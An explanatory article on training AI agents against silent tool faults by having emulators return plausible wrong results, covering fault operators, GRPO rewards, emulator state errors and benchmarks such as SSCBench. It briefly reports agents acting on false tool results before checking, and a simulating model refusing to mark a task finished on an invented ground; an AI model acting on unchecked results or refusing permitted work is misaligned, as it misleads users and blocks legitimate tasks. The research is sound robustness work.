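# Training AI agents to check tool results by feeding them plausible wrong ones

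## Tool failures that raise no error, and tools played by software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model carries out a task by taking actions and using the result of each to choose the next. Most of these actions go through tools, such as a web search, a database query, a code runner or a service that issues refunds. The agent gets almost all of its information about the current state of the world from these tools. An error message alerts the agent to a failure, but a tool can also return a believable wrong answer with nothing in it to mark the problem. Developers can produce such answers deliberately during training by replacing the real tools with software that imitates them, and can reward the agent when it still completes the task correctly. They hope the agent will learn to check tool results against other evidence before acting on them.

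### What an agent receives from a tool

To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a short structured text with the tool's name and its arguments (an order number, for example). A component separate from the model then parses the text and runs the tool. Winston and Just call this component the tool executor in *A Taxonomy of Failures in Tool-Augmented LLMs*. The surrounding software adds the tool's reply, called the tool result, to the text that the model reads before its next step.

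Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026) express this loop in symbols in *CM2*. The agent picks an action *a* based on the history *h* of everything visible so far, and receives an observation *r* = *T*(*a*) from the tool *T*. The observation joins the history, and the loop repeats until the agent gives its final reply.

The agent's history contains only reports about the world, never its true state. In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated by a Free 8B Language Model*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat tool use as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard framework for choosing actions without full sight of the situation. The environment has a state, and the agent has to act only on an observation that depends on that state. Most of the time the two agree closely enough that the distinction doesn't matter. When a tool result is wrong, however,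 the database holds one value and the agent sees another.

Consider an agent that handles refunds for an online shop. A customer asks for money back, and the agent calls a tool that looks up the order. The clean result, meaning what the tool returns when it works properly, is this record:

```
{
  "items": [{"price": 40}, {"price": 25}, {"price": 15}],
  "item_count": 3,
  "total": 80,
  "status": "delivered",
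  "updated_at": "2026-11-02 09:30"
}
```

Parts of this record can be checked against each other. The three prices add up to the total, and the number of entries in the list matches the item count. Nothing else in the record confirms the status or the update time, so an agent would have to look elsewhere to check them.

### Loud and silent faults

A loud fault is a tool failure that comes with a signal, such as an error message or a timeout. The Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools, has a flag for this called "isError". When a call runs into a service failure, a badly formatted date or a broken business rule, the tool returns a result with the flag set to true and a description of the problem. The standard recommends that the software around the model pass these errors to the model so that it can correct the call and try again.

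A silent fault is a tool result that is well formed and plausible but wrong, stale or incomplete, with no error signal. Format checks do little to catch it. The same standard lets a tool declare the shape of its output and recommends that the receiving software validate each result against that shape, but an order total of 60 has the same shape as an order total of 80. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, makes nearly the same distinction but uses "quiet" instead of "silent". Winston and Just similarly separate exceptions from empty or incorrect responses, though for the whole system and not only its tools.

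Silent faults have ordinary causes: stale results, for example, often come from a cache, a store of recent answers that a service keeps for speed. If the shop grants a partial refund at noon but the cache copied the order at eleven, the lookup tool can keep returning the eleven o'clock version, with every field present and of the right type.

Truncated results often come from paging, which splits a long list into pages. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested 14 public research APIs (interfaces that programs use to query a service) by requesting more records per page than the service allows. Six returned fewer records than requested, with no error and with HTTP 200, the web's standard code for success. An agent that treats such a list as complete will undercount.

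An altered result has a wrong value where the correct one should be. The simplest cause is a faulty data source. If someone imports a price list with a mistake in it, every later lookup returns the wrong price. A service can also return wrong values by running a different query from the one it received. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial people-search service. A search for vice presidents at companies of a certain size found 28,417 people when the caller wrote the size range as "51,200". With a hyphen in place of the comma, the count rose to 160,884, the same as with no size filter, because the service had dropped the filter and still reported success. When the caller wrote "vice_president" where the service uses "vp", the count was zero. The inflated count is harder to notice because it looks like any other search result, whereas a zero might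 make a careful reader suspicious.

The last kind of failure involves actions rather than lookups. For example, a refund tool may report that a refund has gone through, but then a later step in the payment system fails and no money moves. Dip and colleagues list the corresponding rule, that a read after a write should return the new value, among the properties of any correct API, but they did not test services for it.

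Dip and colleagues found at least one silent fault in 11 of 15 public research APIs, and one misnamed filter inflated a count 691-fold. In the SilentProbe study, Li and colleagues sent 219 slightly wrong requests to live services from 27 vendors. When a service declared its rules for a parameter in machine-readable form, wrong values produced an error in all 111 cases. When the rules appeared only in text written for human readers, 44 of 61 wrong values failed silently. In a public collection of API descriptions, only 15.2% of about 721,000 parameters had machine-readable rules.

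Both teams deliberately sent faulty requests of the kind a language model might plausibly make, so the figures describe how services handle those requests, not how often a correct request gets a wrong answer. Neither study measured stale caches or bad source data. Li and colleagues also reached all their vendors through one intermediary, Monid, the company they belong to. Still, the studies leave little doubt that an agent using real services will encounter silent faults.

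### Why training uses emulated tools

A tool emulator is software, often a language model, that writes replies in place of a real tool. ToolEmu, an influential early example from 2023, uses a language model to play the tools so that researchers can test agents for risky behavior. Zhang and colleagues note that it does so without the actual tool infrastructure. If an agent deletes the wrong files in an emulator, no real files are lost.

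Simulated tools are useful in training mostly for practical reasons. According to *GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a typical web search service takes two to three seconds per query and may cap use at 100 queries per minute, while reinforcement learning can require millions of interactions. At that cap, a million searches would take about a week. Real services also charge per call, and engineers have to keep each connection working as the services change. Ren and colleagues built a model that imitates more than 20,000 tools with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

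An emulator can imitate a system without having access to it. *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025) describes Simia, a framework in which OpenAI's o4-mini model writes each tool result based on the tool descriptions, the expected reply format, one example run and the history so far. At the end, the same model judges whether the agent completed the task. On office tasks, a 7-billion-parameter agent trained against the emulator scored 64.7 on tasks with two applications and 34.5 on tasks with three, compared with 60.8 and 28.6 for an agent trained in the real environment. One likely reason is that the emulator wrote more informative failure messages, for instance pointing out an overlap with a lunch break where the real environment returned a short fixed text. Training for silent faults requires the opposite, because those faults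 raise no error.

Later work has made emulators cheaper. In Tang and colleagues' system, one freely available 8-billion-parameter model generates the tasks, simulates the user and the tools, and evaluates the outcome. Zhang and colleagues' emulator covers more than 5,000 tools and replays recorded results when they are available.

Tang and colleagues argue that an emulator need not reproduce the real world. If a simulated weather service reports light rain and 52 °F in Seattle, the actual weather matters less than whether the agent chose the right tool, passed the right city and date, and read the reply correctly. This seems right for learning to use tools but less convincing for learning to doubt them, because a result is wrong only if it differs from a correct one. For an emulator to misstate an order's total, it or the software around it has to keep track of the true total.

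Ordinary emulators are also unlikely to produce the silent faults that real services do. As Li and colleagues point out in the SilentProbe study, an emulator writes replies that fit a tool's documentation, and no documentation mentions that the service will quietly discard a filter. Ren and colleagues did include failures in their emulator's training data, but these are calls with wrong types, missing arguments, surplus arguments or invalid values, each paired with an appropriate error message, so none of them is silent. A developer who wants silent faults has to add them, using a rule or a model that rewrites the clean result.

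Emulators make mistakes too, however, and some of these are silent. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) gave seven large language models the state of a system, a tool call and the tool's code, and asked for the reply and the new state. When the call changed nothing, the models got the state right in at least 97% of cases. When the call changed one or two things, one of the models, DeepSeek-V3.2, got the reply exactly right 80% of the time but the state exactly right only 22% of the time. Part of this gap may not reflect real errors, because a stored state can include details, such as clock times, that the model had no way to know. But an emulator that confirms a refund and then fails to record it has created a silent fault that nobody planned. If the reward depends on the same incorrect state, the agent may receive a low score for a correct action.

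### Rollouts, rewards and group scores

Reinforcement learning scores a model's attempts at a task and makes the better-scoring behavior more likely. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a reinforcement learning algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) for mathematical reasoning. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) describes GRPO as the predominant algorithm in recent research on training agents.

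In one round of training, the agent attempts a task several times from the beginning. Each complete attempt, including the reasoning, tool calls and results, is called a rollout. Rollouts differ because the model's word choice is partly random. Simia uses 16 rollouts per task, and *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) uses 8 in its GRPO runs. Each rollout then receives a reward. The simplest is an outcome reward, which is 1 if the task ended correctly and 0 if it did not.

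A reward of 1 means little by itself, since the task may have been easy. An older method, PPO, trains a second network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group, which saves the memory and computation that the second network would use. For a group of *G* rollouts with rewards *R*₁ to *R*<sub>G</sub>, the advantage of rollout *i* is

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*₁ … *R*<sub>G</sub>) ÷ standard deviation of *R*₁ … *R*<sub>G</sub>

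Suppose the emulator returns a wrong order total and two of eight rollouts still end with the correct refund. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each successful rollout has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failed one about −0.58. Training then makes what the agent wrote in the two successes more likely and what it wrote in the six failures less likely, and limits how far a single update can move the model.

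In this basic form, every token (word or piece of a word) that the agent wrote in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the agent added up the prices and noticed that they did not match the total, that step gets 1.73, and so does a polite greeting in the same rollout. It takes many groups for training to reinforce the steps that tend to accompany success more than the filler. Training normally masks out the tool's own text, so the model does not learn to write the wrong total just because it appeared in a tool result.

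If a task is so hard that all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) explains that such a group contributes nothing to the update, and neither does a group in which all eight succeed with equal rewards. A rare success gets a large advantage, about 2.65 when one rollout in eight succeeds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats this as a trade-off of dividing by the standard deviation, because it gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

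This procedure rewards only the outcome, so an agent that adds up the prices gets the same reward as one that guesses the right refund. It is therefore unclear whether training on planted wrong results teaches agents to cross-check (test a result against another source, a repeated call or a known constraint) or teaches them something else that also raises the success rate, such as calling every tool twice out of habit. If the emulator repeats the wrong total in every reply and adjusts the prices to match, the reward penalizes the agent for an error it had no way to detect. A developer who plants a fault also has to leave evidence of it that the agent can find, without making the fault obvious.

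## How an emulator produces a wrong result that looks right

To return a wrong result on purpose, an emulator has to keep the true state of the simulated world separate from what the agent reads about it. A corruption operator *C*, which can be a rule or a model, turns a tool's clean result *x* into a silent fault *C*(*x*). The agent receives *C*(*x*) instead of *x*, but the reward still depends on the true state.

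### Planting one fault, step by step

The emulator first needs a rule for which call to corrupt. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) uses a simple rule in RetryRealistic, a test environment where agents work with real files, small databases and a local web server. Each task names a target tool and, if needed, text that must appear in the call's arguments. The fault occurs on the first call that matches. In the refund example, the rule could name the lookup tool and require the customer's order number in the arguments.

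Once a call matches, the emulator runs it normally and keeps the clean result. It applies the operator to a copy and checks the copy. A corrupted order record should keep the same fields and value types, because a word where a number belongs would reveal the fault. The check should also confirm that the copy differs from the clean result. In RetryRealistic, the fault that shortens or rescales results fired in 307 runs, but in 84 of them it changed nothing, because the tool had returned a single row, an error, or a web reply with no numbers to rescale. When a check fails, the emulator can draw another corruption, or return the clean result and record that no fault occurred.

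The emulator then logs the correct and wrong versions of the result, the operator used, and the step at which it acted, and passes only the wrong version to the agent. The log lets a developer tell whether an agent adopted a planted value, made its own arithmetic mistake, or never encountered the fault. Kaynar and colleagues kept the 84 unchanged results in their totals, so their figures for this fault include runs without it and probably understate its effect.

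### Four operators applied to one order

The table applies each operator to the order record from the refund example. The customer wants to return the item that cost 25.

| Operator | What the agent reads | What is true |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | Status "shipped", updated 30 October | Status "delivered", updated 2 November |
| Truncated | Two items, priced 40 and 25 | Three items, priced 40, 25 and 15 |
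| Altered | Second item priced 52 | Second item priced 25 |
| False acknowledgement | Refund of 25 completed | No money has moved |

The easiest way to produce a stale result is to return a saved copy of the record from before its last change. The fields in that copy, including the update time, were all true at the same time, so they agree with each other. If the operator swaps in the old status but leaves the new update time, it produces a record that never existed, which real caches rarely do.

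When an operator truncates or alters a result, the developer has to decide whether it should also update the fields that depend on the changed one. This choice largely determines whether the reply itself contains evidence of the fault. If a price of 25 becomes 52 and nothing else changes, the prices add up to 107 but the stated total is still 80. An operator that also changes the total to 107 removes that contradiction. Likewise, an operator that cuts the list to two items can leave the item count at 3 and the total at 80, or change them to 2 and 65.

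In a false acknowledgement, by contrast, the emulator returns exactly the reply the agent would have read if all had gone well, but skips the update to the simulated payment records. *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under disturbed conditions, calls this a silent no-op and lists it among the faults for future versions, along with stale results and plausible but incorrect data.

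### Code that edits a real result

The cheapest design runs the tool and lets ordinary code change its output. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, do this with a code executor, a tool that runs programs the agent writes. Their agents had to solve 300 arithmetic problems to three decimal places. After each successful run, the emulator replaced every number *o* in the printed output with

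*o*′ = *s* × *o* × *r* or *o*′ = *s* × *o* ÷ *r*, where *r* = 1 + *p*/100

Here *p* sets the size of the error, multiplying or dividing sets its direction, and *s* is +1 or −1, so half of the problems also get the wrong sign. If the correct answer is 80, *p* is 10 and the sign stays the same, the agent reads either 88 or about 72.73.

In the milder of two settings, Yang and colleagues draw *p* log-uniformly between 1 and 100, so it falls between 1 and 10 as often as between 10 and 100. A uniform draw would put *p* above 10 about 91% of the time, and few of the errors would be small. In the harsher setting, *p* ranges from 101 to 10,000, which multiplies or divides the answer by a factor of about 2 to 101.

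The procedure draws *p* again whenever rounding would hide the error. For example, an answer of 0.004 that grows by 5% still rounds to 0.004. The procedure also keeps the same factor throughout a problem, so an agent that runs its program twice sees the same wrong number twice. If a program crashes, the agent sees the true error message.

The weakness of this design is that the code changes numbers without any information about what they mean. This rarely matters for a code executor, which usually prints little besides the answer, but an order record mixes prices with counts and dates. If the emulator multiplies every number in the record by 1.1, the prices and the total still agree, since 44, 27.5 and 16.5 add up to 88, but the item count becomes 3.3. A developer therefore has to list, for each tool, the fields that each operator may change. The arithmetic can also reveal that a result was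 altered. In most programming languages, 25 × 1.1 comes out as 27.500000000000004, and an agent in training could learn to distrust long decimals instead of checking prices. Rounding to two places removes that clue.

### A language model that rewrites a real result

Code can swap a number, but it can't easily make five web pages agree on a wrong name, so Yang and colleagues use a language model as the operator for web search. They gave each of 418 factual questions three fixed wrong answers, one at each level of plausibility. The most plausible is a real value that was once correct or is easy to confuse with the correct one, such as the former chancellor Olaf Scholz for a question about Germany's chancellor. The next is the right answer to an unrelated question, so the search results might, for example, name the chancellor as "11". The least plausible is an invented name or an absurd number,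 such as the year 54543.

The agent writes its own queries, and a real search service returns up to five results. The model GPT-5.6-Luna then rewrites the titles and passages that address the question so that they support the wrong answer, and leaves unrelated results alone. If no result addresses the question, the model adds the wrong answer to the most relevant one. It also removes the correct answer from web addresses, which might contain it as part of a headline. A final check confirms that the wrong answer appears and that no known form of the correct one does. The emulator stores each edited result, so an identical query returns the same text in every run.

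This check matches known names and spellings, so it can miss a passage that implies the correct answer without stating it. A rewriting model may also change more than it should. Yang and colleagues guarded against that in another experiment, where the tool was a sub-agent, a second language model that summarizes documents on request. They had a model draft false versions of the summaries. One said that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, uses convolution instead of attention. Each false version had to stay five sentences long and keep most of the original wording, with a single edit. The researchers then read all 90 versions themselves, which would not be feasible for millions of training calls.

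*When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) presents ToolMaze, a benchmark in which a language model writes the wrong tool results before the run. ToolMaze has 400 tasks built on 270 simulated tools, and each task has a fixed fault profile that specifies which tool fails and what it returns. The prompt gives the model the call, the normal output and the fields that later steps depend on, and tells it to change the values of those fields without adding or removing any. When the agent makes the matching call, code returns the stored reply, so every agent gets the same wrong text.

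ToolMaze applies nine kinds of corruption, among them negative prices, counts that don't match the list beside them, records updated before their creation, and data about the wrong city. Two of the nine contradict the rest of the prompt. One is to leak internal details, such as a debugging field, though the prompt forbids new fields. The other is to leave out a required field, though the prompt requires all the original ones. Such mistakes are easy to make when a corruption is defined by a paragraph of English, and a developer can find them only by reading or testing the output.

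### A language model that invents the whole reply

In many training systems, no real tool runs and a model writes every reply. Li and colleagues instruct the model in their emulator Simia to reuse any related results from an example conversation, and to generate reasonable ones if there are none. *PhGPO* (2026), which trains agents to plan long sequences of tool calls, gives its simulating model the task, the user's request, the tool's description, the arguments and a shortened history of recent calls.

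This design is the most flexible and the hardest to plant a controlled fault in, because there is no clean result to corrupt. If the simulating model generates an order total of 80, no correct total existed before then, and 80 remains correct only if something stores it. Otherwise, the same call may later return a different number. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026), which trains small agents wholly on simulated tools, addresses this by putting all past calls and replies in the simulating model's prompt, so that the model can recognize an equivalent call and give the same reply. A shortened history like the one *PhGPO* uses offers less protection, since an early reply may be gone by the time the agent repeats the call.

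Invented replies can also have the wrong form. *MCP-Persona* (2026), a benchmark built on simulated versions of personal applications, compared simulators with real tools from the same starting state. A simulator written from documentation alone returned generic error messages, while the real server used its own error codes and a nested structure. This difference matters little for an agent learning which tool to call. But when the fault is meant to be silent, wrong replies have to look like correct ones, or the agent can learn to recognize them by their style without checking their content.

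A developer can repair this design by having the model write the hidden facts first (the full order record, for instance), storing them in ordinary code, and corrupting only what the agent reads. This again gives the emulator a clean result to edit or rewrite. It seems better for training on silent faults, because both the log and the reward require a true value that stays fixed.

### Size, plausibility, persistence, timing and state

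The same operator can teach an agent very different lessons depending on its settings. An error's size and its plausibility are separate choices. A refund of −25 has the same magnitude as the correct one but is absurd, while a price of 52 is more than twice the true price but ordinary for a shop. ToolMaze deliberately uses implausible faults. Its prompt specifies corruption that a person or an AI would find obvious and that common sense or basic logic can expose without any outside check. By contrast, Yang and colleagues' most plausible search answers, such as a former chancellor's name, give the reader no reason for doubt. Training only on faults like ToolMaze's might teach an agent to spot nonsense but not to check results that look normal.

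A fault's persistence determines what a repeated call returns. In ToolMaze, a transient fault affects only the first call to a tool, and a permanent one affects every call. In RetryRealistic, transient faults are all loud and have a 50% chance of clearing on each retry, while truncated results come back degraded every time. ToolMaze also has groups of interchangeable tools. It puts the fault in whichever tool the agent tries first and leaves the others in the group working, so the agent always meets the fault and always has an alternative. Each fault profile is assigned to a task, not a run, so all the rollouts in a training group would face the same fault under this scheme. Their scores would then be easier to compare than if some rollouts had easier faults than others.

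The timing of a fault is harder to control because the agent decides which tools to call and when. Kraishan lets the fault fire once, on the first suitable call at or after the midpoint of the task, counted in user turns. Corrupted results fired in 97% of trials, at a median of step 2. Faults tied to one particular tool fired in only 71% to 74% of trials, at a median of step 5, because they could fire only when the agent used that tool. Comparing these fault types is therefore partly a comparison of early and late faults, and an early fault gives the agent more steps in which to find the error or build on it. Kraishan excluded the trials in which nothing fired, leaving 1,694 of 1,920.

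The last setting is whether the world changes when the agent acts. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tests several cases in which the report of an action doesn't match its effect. In one, the server carries out the action but the connection times out before the agent receives the response. In another, which the paper calls delayed visibility, the action succeeds but a later lookup still shows the old state. A compound action may also take effect only in part.

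Delayed visibility and false acknowledgement can look identical to the agent. In both cases, the refund tool returns a success message, but a lookup moments later shows no refund. If the acknowledgement was false, the agent should try the refund again. If the refund went through but isn't visible yet, a second one would pay the customer twice, so the agent should wait and check again. An emulator that produces only one of these faults would reward a habit that is harmful when the other occurs, so a training set probably needs both.

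### Errors that nobody planned

All of these designs assume that the emulator gets everything else right. But when a language model keeps track of the simulated world, it often makes mistakes. Unlike planted faults, these mistakes don't appear in any log, because the emulator has no correct version to compare them with.

Liu and colleagues measured how often this happens using EnvSimBench, which tests how well a model predicts a tool's reply and the system's new state. They ran seven models on 400 tests drawn from 167 simulated systems. The systems are ordinary programs, so running the code gives the correct answer.

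The models got the new state exactly right in only 10% to 23% of tests on calls that change the state. In a larger set, with 100 tests for each number of changes, the best model was right 81% of the time when the call made one change, 39% with two and 6% with five. A refund can easily make five changes: the order's status, the refunded amount, the update time, a new payment entry and a line in a log. The decline is not perfectly steady, because some large updates repeat one simple pattern, such as blocking ten consecutive days in a calendar.

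The scoring is strict, since one wrong field out of five counts as a complete failure. Unpredictable values such as clock times also contribute, but they appear in only 23% to 28% of the failures on calls with three or more changes, for the six models whose failures Liu and colleagues analyzed. Omission is more common. The models left out new records in 68% to 79% of the failed predictions that should have included one.

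For training, the worst cases are those in which the reply is correct but the hidden state is wrong. The agent then has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. With four of the seven models, 60% to 100% of the wrong states came with a correct reply, at every number of changes from one to five.

Other errors reach the agent directly. In one test, the program accepts three wildlife sightings recorded about 11.6 days apart, but DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected them as duplicates recorded within a minute of each other. Three other models rejected valid map coordinates. Asked to simulate an analysis of one Japanese stock, DeepSeek-V3.2 reported on two and filled in figures for the second. In another test, it refused to mark a task as finished on the grounds that the task was already complete, although its prompt listed the task as in progress.

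Neither more reasoning nor special training has solved this so far. With reasoning switched on, the seven models got 19% to 25% of the state-changing calls exactly right. Liu and colleagues trained a small model, with 4 billion parameters, specifically for this task, and it got 12 more of the 400 tests right than the best large model (45.3% versus 42.3%). These figures may overstate how accurate emulators are in everyday use, because EnvSimBench supplies the full state and the program code, while a model that invents its replies typically has only tool descriptions and a history.

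Errors can also enter before the agent takes its first step, when a model generates the environment and its tasks. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) examined 500 model-generated websites for shopping, banking, healthcare and other uses. The average site had 12.4 defects, such as broken links, invalid field values, details that contradicted each other across pages, and missing buttons. The researchers found action sequences that completed only 48.6% of the tasks. Their search had a length limit, so some of the remaining tasks may have had longer solutions, but human testers completed only 36.9%. Websites have more parts that can break than a set of tools does, so the share of impossible tasks in a tool emulator may well be lower.

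With an outcome reward and group scores, an impossible task mostly wastes computation because every rollout fails, but a wrong state can push training in the wrong direction. If the emulator loses track of refunds at random, some correct rollouts fail and some careless ones pass, and the agent learns from those misleading results. An agent that checks when it sees a contradiction may find no consistent answer and learn that checking wastes steps.

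Zhang and colleagues repaired their sites before training. Program checks and language models looked for defects, and a repair step fixed the most serious ones first. These steps repeated until each task had a workable path. The process took about 18 minutes per site and raised the share of workable tasks to 94.8%, compared with 53.2% for simple program checks alone. While the agent worked, code handled ordinary actions such as following a link. A model could propose changes to stored data only at marked events, such as submitting an order, and code rejected any proposal that touched the wrong fields or broke the site's rules.

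Agents trained with the full process completed 58.7% of tasks on sites they had not seen, compared with 38.5% for agents trained without the check that tasks are workable and 48.1% for those trained without the check on proposed changes. These agents had fewer than 10 million parameters, so the effect of removing each check might differ for a large language model. A developer who plans to plant faults can still use the basic test by running each task with every corruption operator switched off and keeping it only if a correct sequence of actions earns the full reward.

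## When a wrong result can be detected at all

An agent can catch a wrong tool result only if something it can read would look different if that result were correct. Take the order record from the refund example, with the second item's price changed from 25 to 52, and imagine that the agent gets this record in two shops. In the first shop, the item really costs 52. In the second, it costs 25, but the order total, the invoice and everything else the agent can read fit a price of 52. The correct refund is 52 in the first shop and 25 in the second, but the agent reads the same text in both, so training can't teach it to tell them apart.

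### Two worlds that look the same

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this limit for tool-using agents in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*. In their main example, a user asks an agent to cancel the reservation for a named person, but two reservations match the name and the search may show only one. A "world" consists of the records, the tools, the user and standing instructions such as the system prompt. Two worlds are observationally equivalent if, whatever has happened so far, every lookup the agent can make returns each result with the same probability in both.

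Let *α*<sub>w</sub>(*π*) be the probability that an agent with policy *π* (its rule for choosing the next move) acts in world *w* before asking the user anything. If *w* and *w*′ are observationally equivalent, then *α*<sub>w</sub>(*π*) = *α*<sub>w′</sub>(*π*) for every policy, however capable the model. This is because the agent chooses its first move from the same text in both worlds, so it makes each choice with the same probability. If that move is a lookup, the reply also has the same distribution in both worlds, and the same argument applies to the next move.

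An approximate version applies when the two worlds look similar but not identical. If a clue distinguishes them in only 5% of runs, the agent's rate of acting can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

The same paper shows what happens when a developer adds a check, such as a warning in the prompt or a program that inspects each call. If two worlds are equivalent, the check lowers the chance of acting by exactly the same amount in both. An experiment by Zhao and colleagues comes close to this prediction. They added a prompt line telling agents to ask when a description fits more than one record. The line cut most agents' rate of acting by more than 20 points when only one record matched. But it didn't make agents more selective when the search returned only the first match. With the line, every agent's rate of acting differed by at most 9 points between one matching record and two.

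Engineers use a similar condition when diagnosing faults in machines. In *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms* (Cassez, 2010), a diagnoser sees only some of a system's events and has to announce whether a fault has occurred. It can do so within a given delay if and only if no faulty run, followed for that long after the fault, produces the same observations as a fault-free run. The delay matters for agents too, because evidence that arrives after the refund has gone out can't prevent the mistake. Unlike Cassez's diagnoser, which only watches, an agent can choose to look something up.

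An undetectable fault adds noise to training. Suppose the emulator plants such a fault in two of eight rollouts, and the agent does the same sensible thing in all eight. Six rollouts get a reward of 1 and two get 0, so under GRPO the six have an advantage of about 0.58 and the two about −1.73. The update makes everything the agent wrote in those two rollouts less likely, including any cross-check, although nothing it wrote caused the failure. Over many groups these random penalties should roughly cancel out. If all eight rollouts contain the fault, they normally all fail, and the group provides no training signal. But if one reaches the right refund by accident, perhaps by misreading 52 as 25, it gets a large advantage.

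The agent can still learn how often a certain kind of result is wrong. If planted price errors are common and training rewards caution, it may come to doubt every price. It will then doubt a correct price of 52 as often as a wrong one that looks the same. Most results in deployment are correct, so false alarms about correct results may well outnumber the errors it catches.

### What counts as counterevidence

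For an agent to have a chance, it needs access to counterevidence, meaning information that contradicts the wrong result and is at least as authoritative. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, turn this into a precise test. SSCBench is a benchmark that plants faults in τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks at a shop and an airline. Its definition of counterevidence has five requirements, which work as follows for the false price of 52:

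- Authority: the source must be at least as authoritative about the price as the tool result. The shop's payment records would do, but a remark in a product review would not.
- Entity: the evidence must concern the same order. What another customer paid for the same item is no help.
- Scope: it must concern the same state or request. If someone has changed the order since, a new lookup describes a different state.
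- Independence: the fault must not have altered the evidence to match. An order total that the corruption operator has recalculated fails this requirement.
- Sufficiency: together with what the agent knows about the task and its tools, the evidence must actually contradict the result. A current catalogue price of 25 doesn't, because the price may have changed since the order.

Whether evidence is independent depends on where the information came from, so it can arrive in the same reply as the fault. For example, if the fault changes a price to 52 but leaves the total at 80, the total counts as independent evidence. Facts known only to the developer don't count, and neither do the agent's own statements.

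The definition also includes timing. Let *T*<sub>E</sub> be the step at which the agent has all the counterevidence in view, and *T*<sub>S</sub> the step after the fault at which it first uses the affected fact. Telling the customer the price is a use, while looking it up again is not. He and colleagues accept a fault if at least one legal continuation from the moment of the fault gives

*T*<sub>E</sub> < *T*<sub>S</sub> < ∞

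A silent fault is detectable in principle if a legal continuation can reveal it before the agent uses the wrong result. He et al. call such a fault "pre-use revealable". A continuation is legal if it stays within the agent's permissions and takes its arguments, such as order numbers, from what the agent has read or can find through its tools.

### SSCBench's faults and results

Each fault in SSCBench has a fault contract, which specifies the entity the fault concerns, the false statement, the source that can refute it and why the two conflict. The benchmark has four corruption operators. The table gives results from each model's first run of each case.

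| Operator | Planted fault | Counterevidence | In view before first use | Runs that adopted the fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | The return flight has an earlier date | The outbound date in the same reply | 149 of 149 | 149 of 149 |
| PaySource | The payment has the wrong category | The payment identifier in the same reply | 150 of 150 | 89 of 150 |
| ItemOption | An ordered item shows a different option | The product record, once matched to the item | 40 of 91 | 47 of 58 |
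| WriteEffect | A booking change fails but the tool reports success | A new lookup of the booking | 57 of 141 | 101 of 141 |

The adoption rate is the share of exposed runs in which the agent adopts the fault, meaning it treats the wrong value as true in at least one message or action. The ItemOption adoption figure has a smaller total because it excludes control cases.

To admit a case, He and colleagues required a witness, which is a recorded continuation, with the fault switched on, in which permitted calls reveal the counterevidence before the first use. A fault-free run can't serve as a witness because it doesn't show that the evidence survives the corruption. The researchers went through candidates in a fixed order, without looking at how the tested agents performed, until each operator had 30 cases. For ItemOption, this took 84 candidates. They treated cases without a known witness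 as unresolved, since a longer search might have found one.

They then tested five models (two from DeepSeek, two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, and Claude Sonnet 5) in 1,191 runs with faults. For each model, they added faults only to tasks it had already solved without them.

Many agents never saw the counterevidence that the admission test had found. Of the 101 WriteEffect runs that adopted the fault, 57 never looked at the booking again, 27 saw that the change was missing only after first relying on the success message, and 17 saw it before. All 84 runs that didn't see the evidence in time adopted the fault, compared with 17 of the 57 runs that saw it in time. The overall adoption rate of 72% therefore includes some agents that disregarded evidence and many more that had not yet looked for any.

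The models differed sharply in whether and when they saw the evidence. GPT-5.6-Luna saw it in time in all 29 of its WriteEffect runs, GPT-5.6-Terra saw it too late in 20 of 25, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did not see it in any of its 30. In 26 of the 27 runs where the evidence came late, the agent no longer claimed at the end that the change had gone through, but it had already relied on the false report.

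The ReturnDate results are worse. The wrong return date falls before the outbound date beside it, which is impossible, but the agent adopted it in all 149 runs. Whether a fault is detectable in principle depends on the fault and the information around it, so a fault can be detectable even if no agent notices it.

These figures come from two simulated businesses and four kinds of fault, so they are not estimates for agents in general. Comparing early and late evidence also doesn't isolate the effect of timing, since an agent that looks early may be more careful in other ways. The automatic labels seem fairly reliable, as they matched human reviewers' final verdict on adoption in 111 of 120 sampled runs.

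### Ways to expose a fault in the order record

The easiest check uses only the tool's reply. An agent that adds up the prices or counts the items will notice an error if the operator that corrupted the reply left the total or the count unchanged. But it may not know which value is wrong. If one of three prices is changed from 25 to 52, the prices add up to 27 more than the total, and the error could be in any of the prices or in the total.

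A count of matching records can change whether an agent acts on an incomplete search result. Zhao and colleagues tested Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra on searches with two matching records. When the search returned only the first record and didn't indicate that there was a second, the models acted on the first in 93% to 100% of runs. When the result also gave a total of 2, they opened the second record every time and never acted. Most of the 36 earlier models in the study benefited less from the count and often still acted on the first record.

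The update time can help expose a stale copy, but only alongside another fact. A record last updated on 30 October isn't suspicious by itself, because an order can stay unchanged for weeks. The date is evidence against the record if the agent knows that the order changed on 2 November, for example because it made the change itself. Without such a fact, an old date is only a reason to look further, and an operator that puts a new date on the old status removes that reason too.

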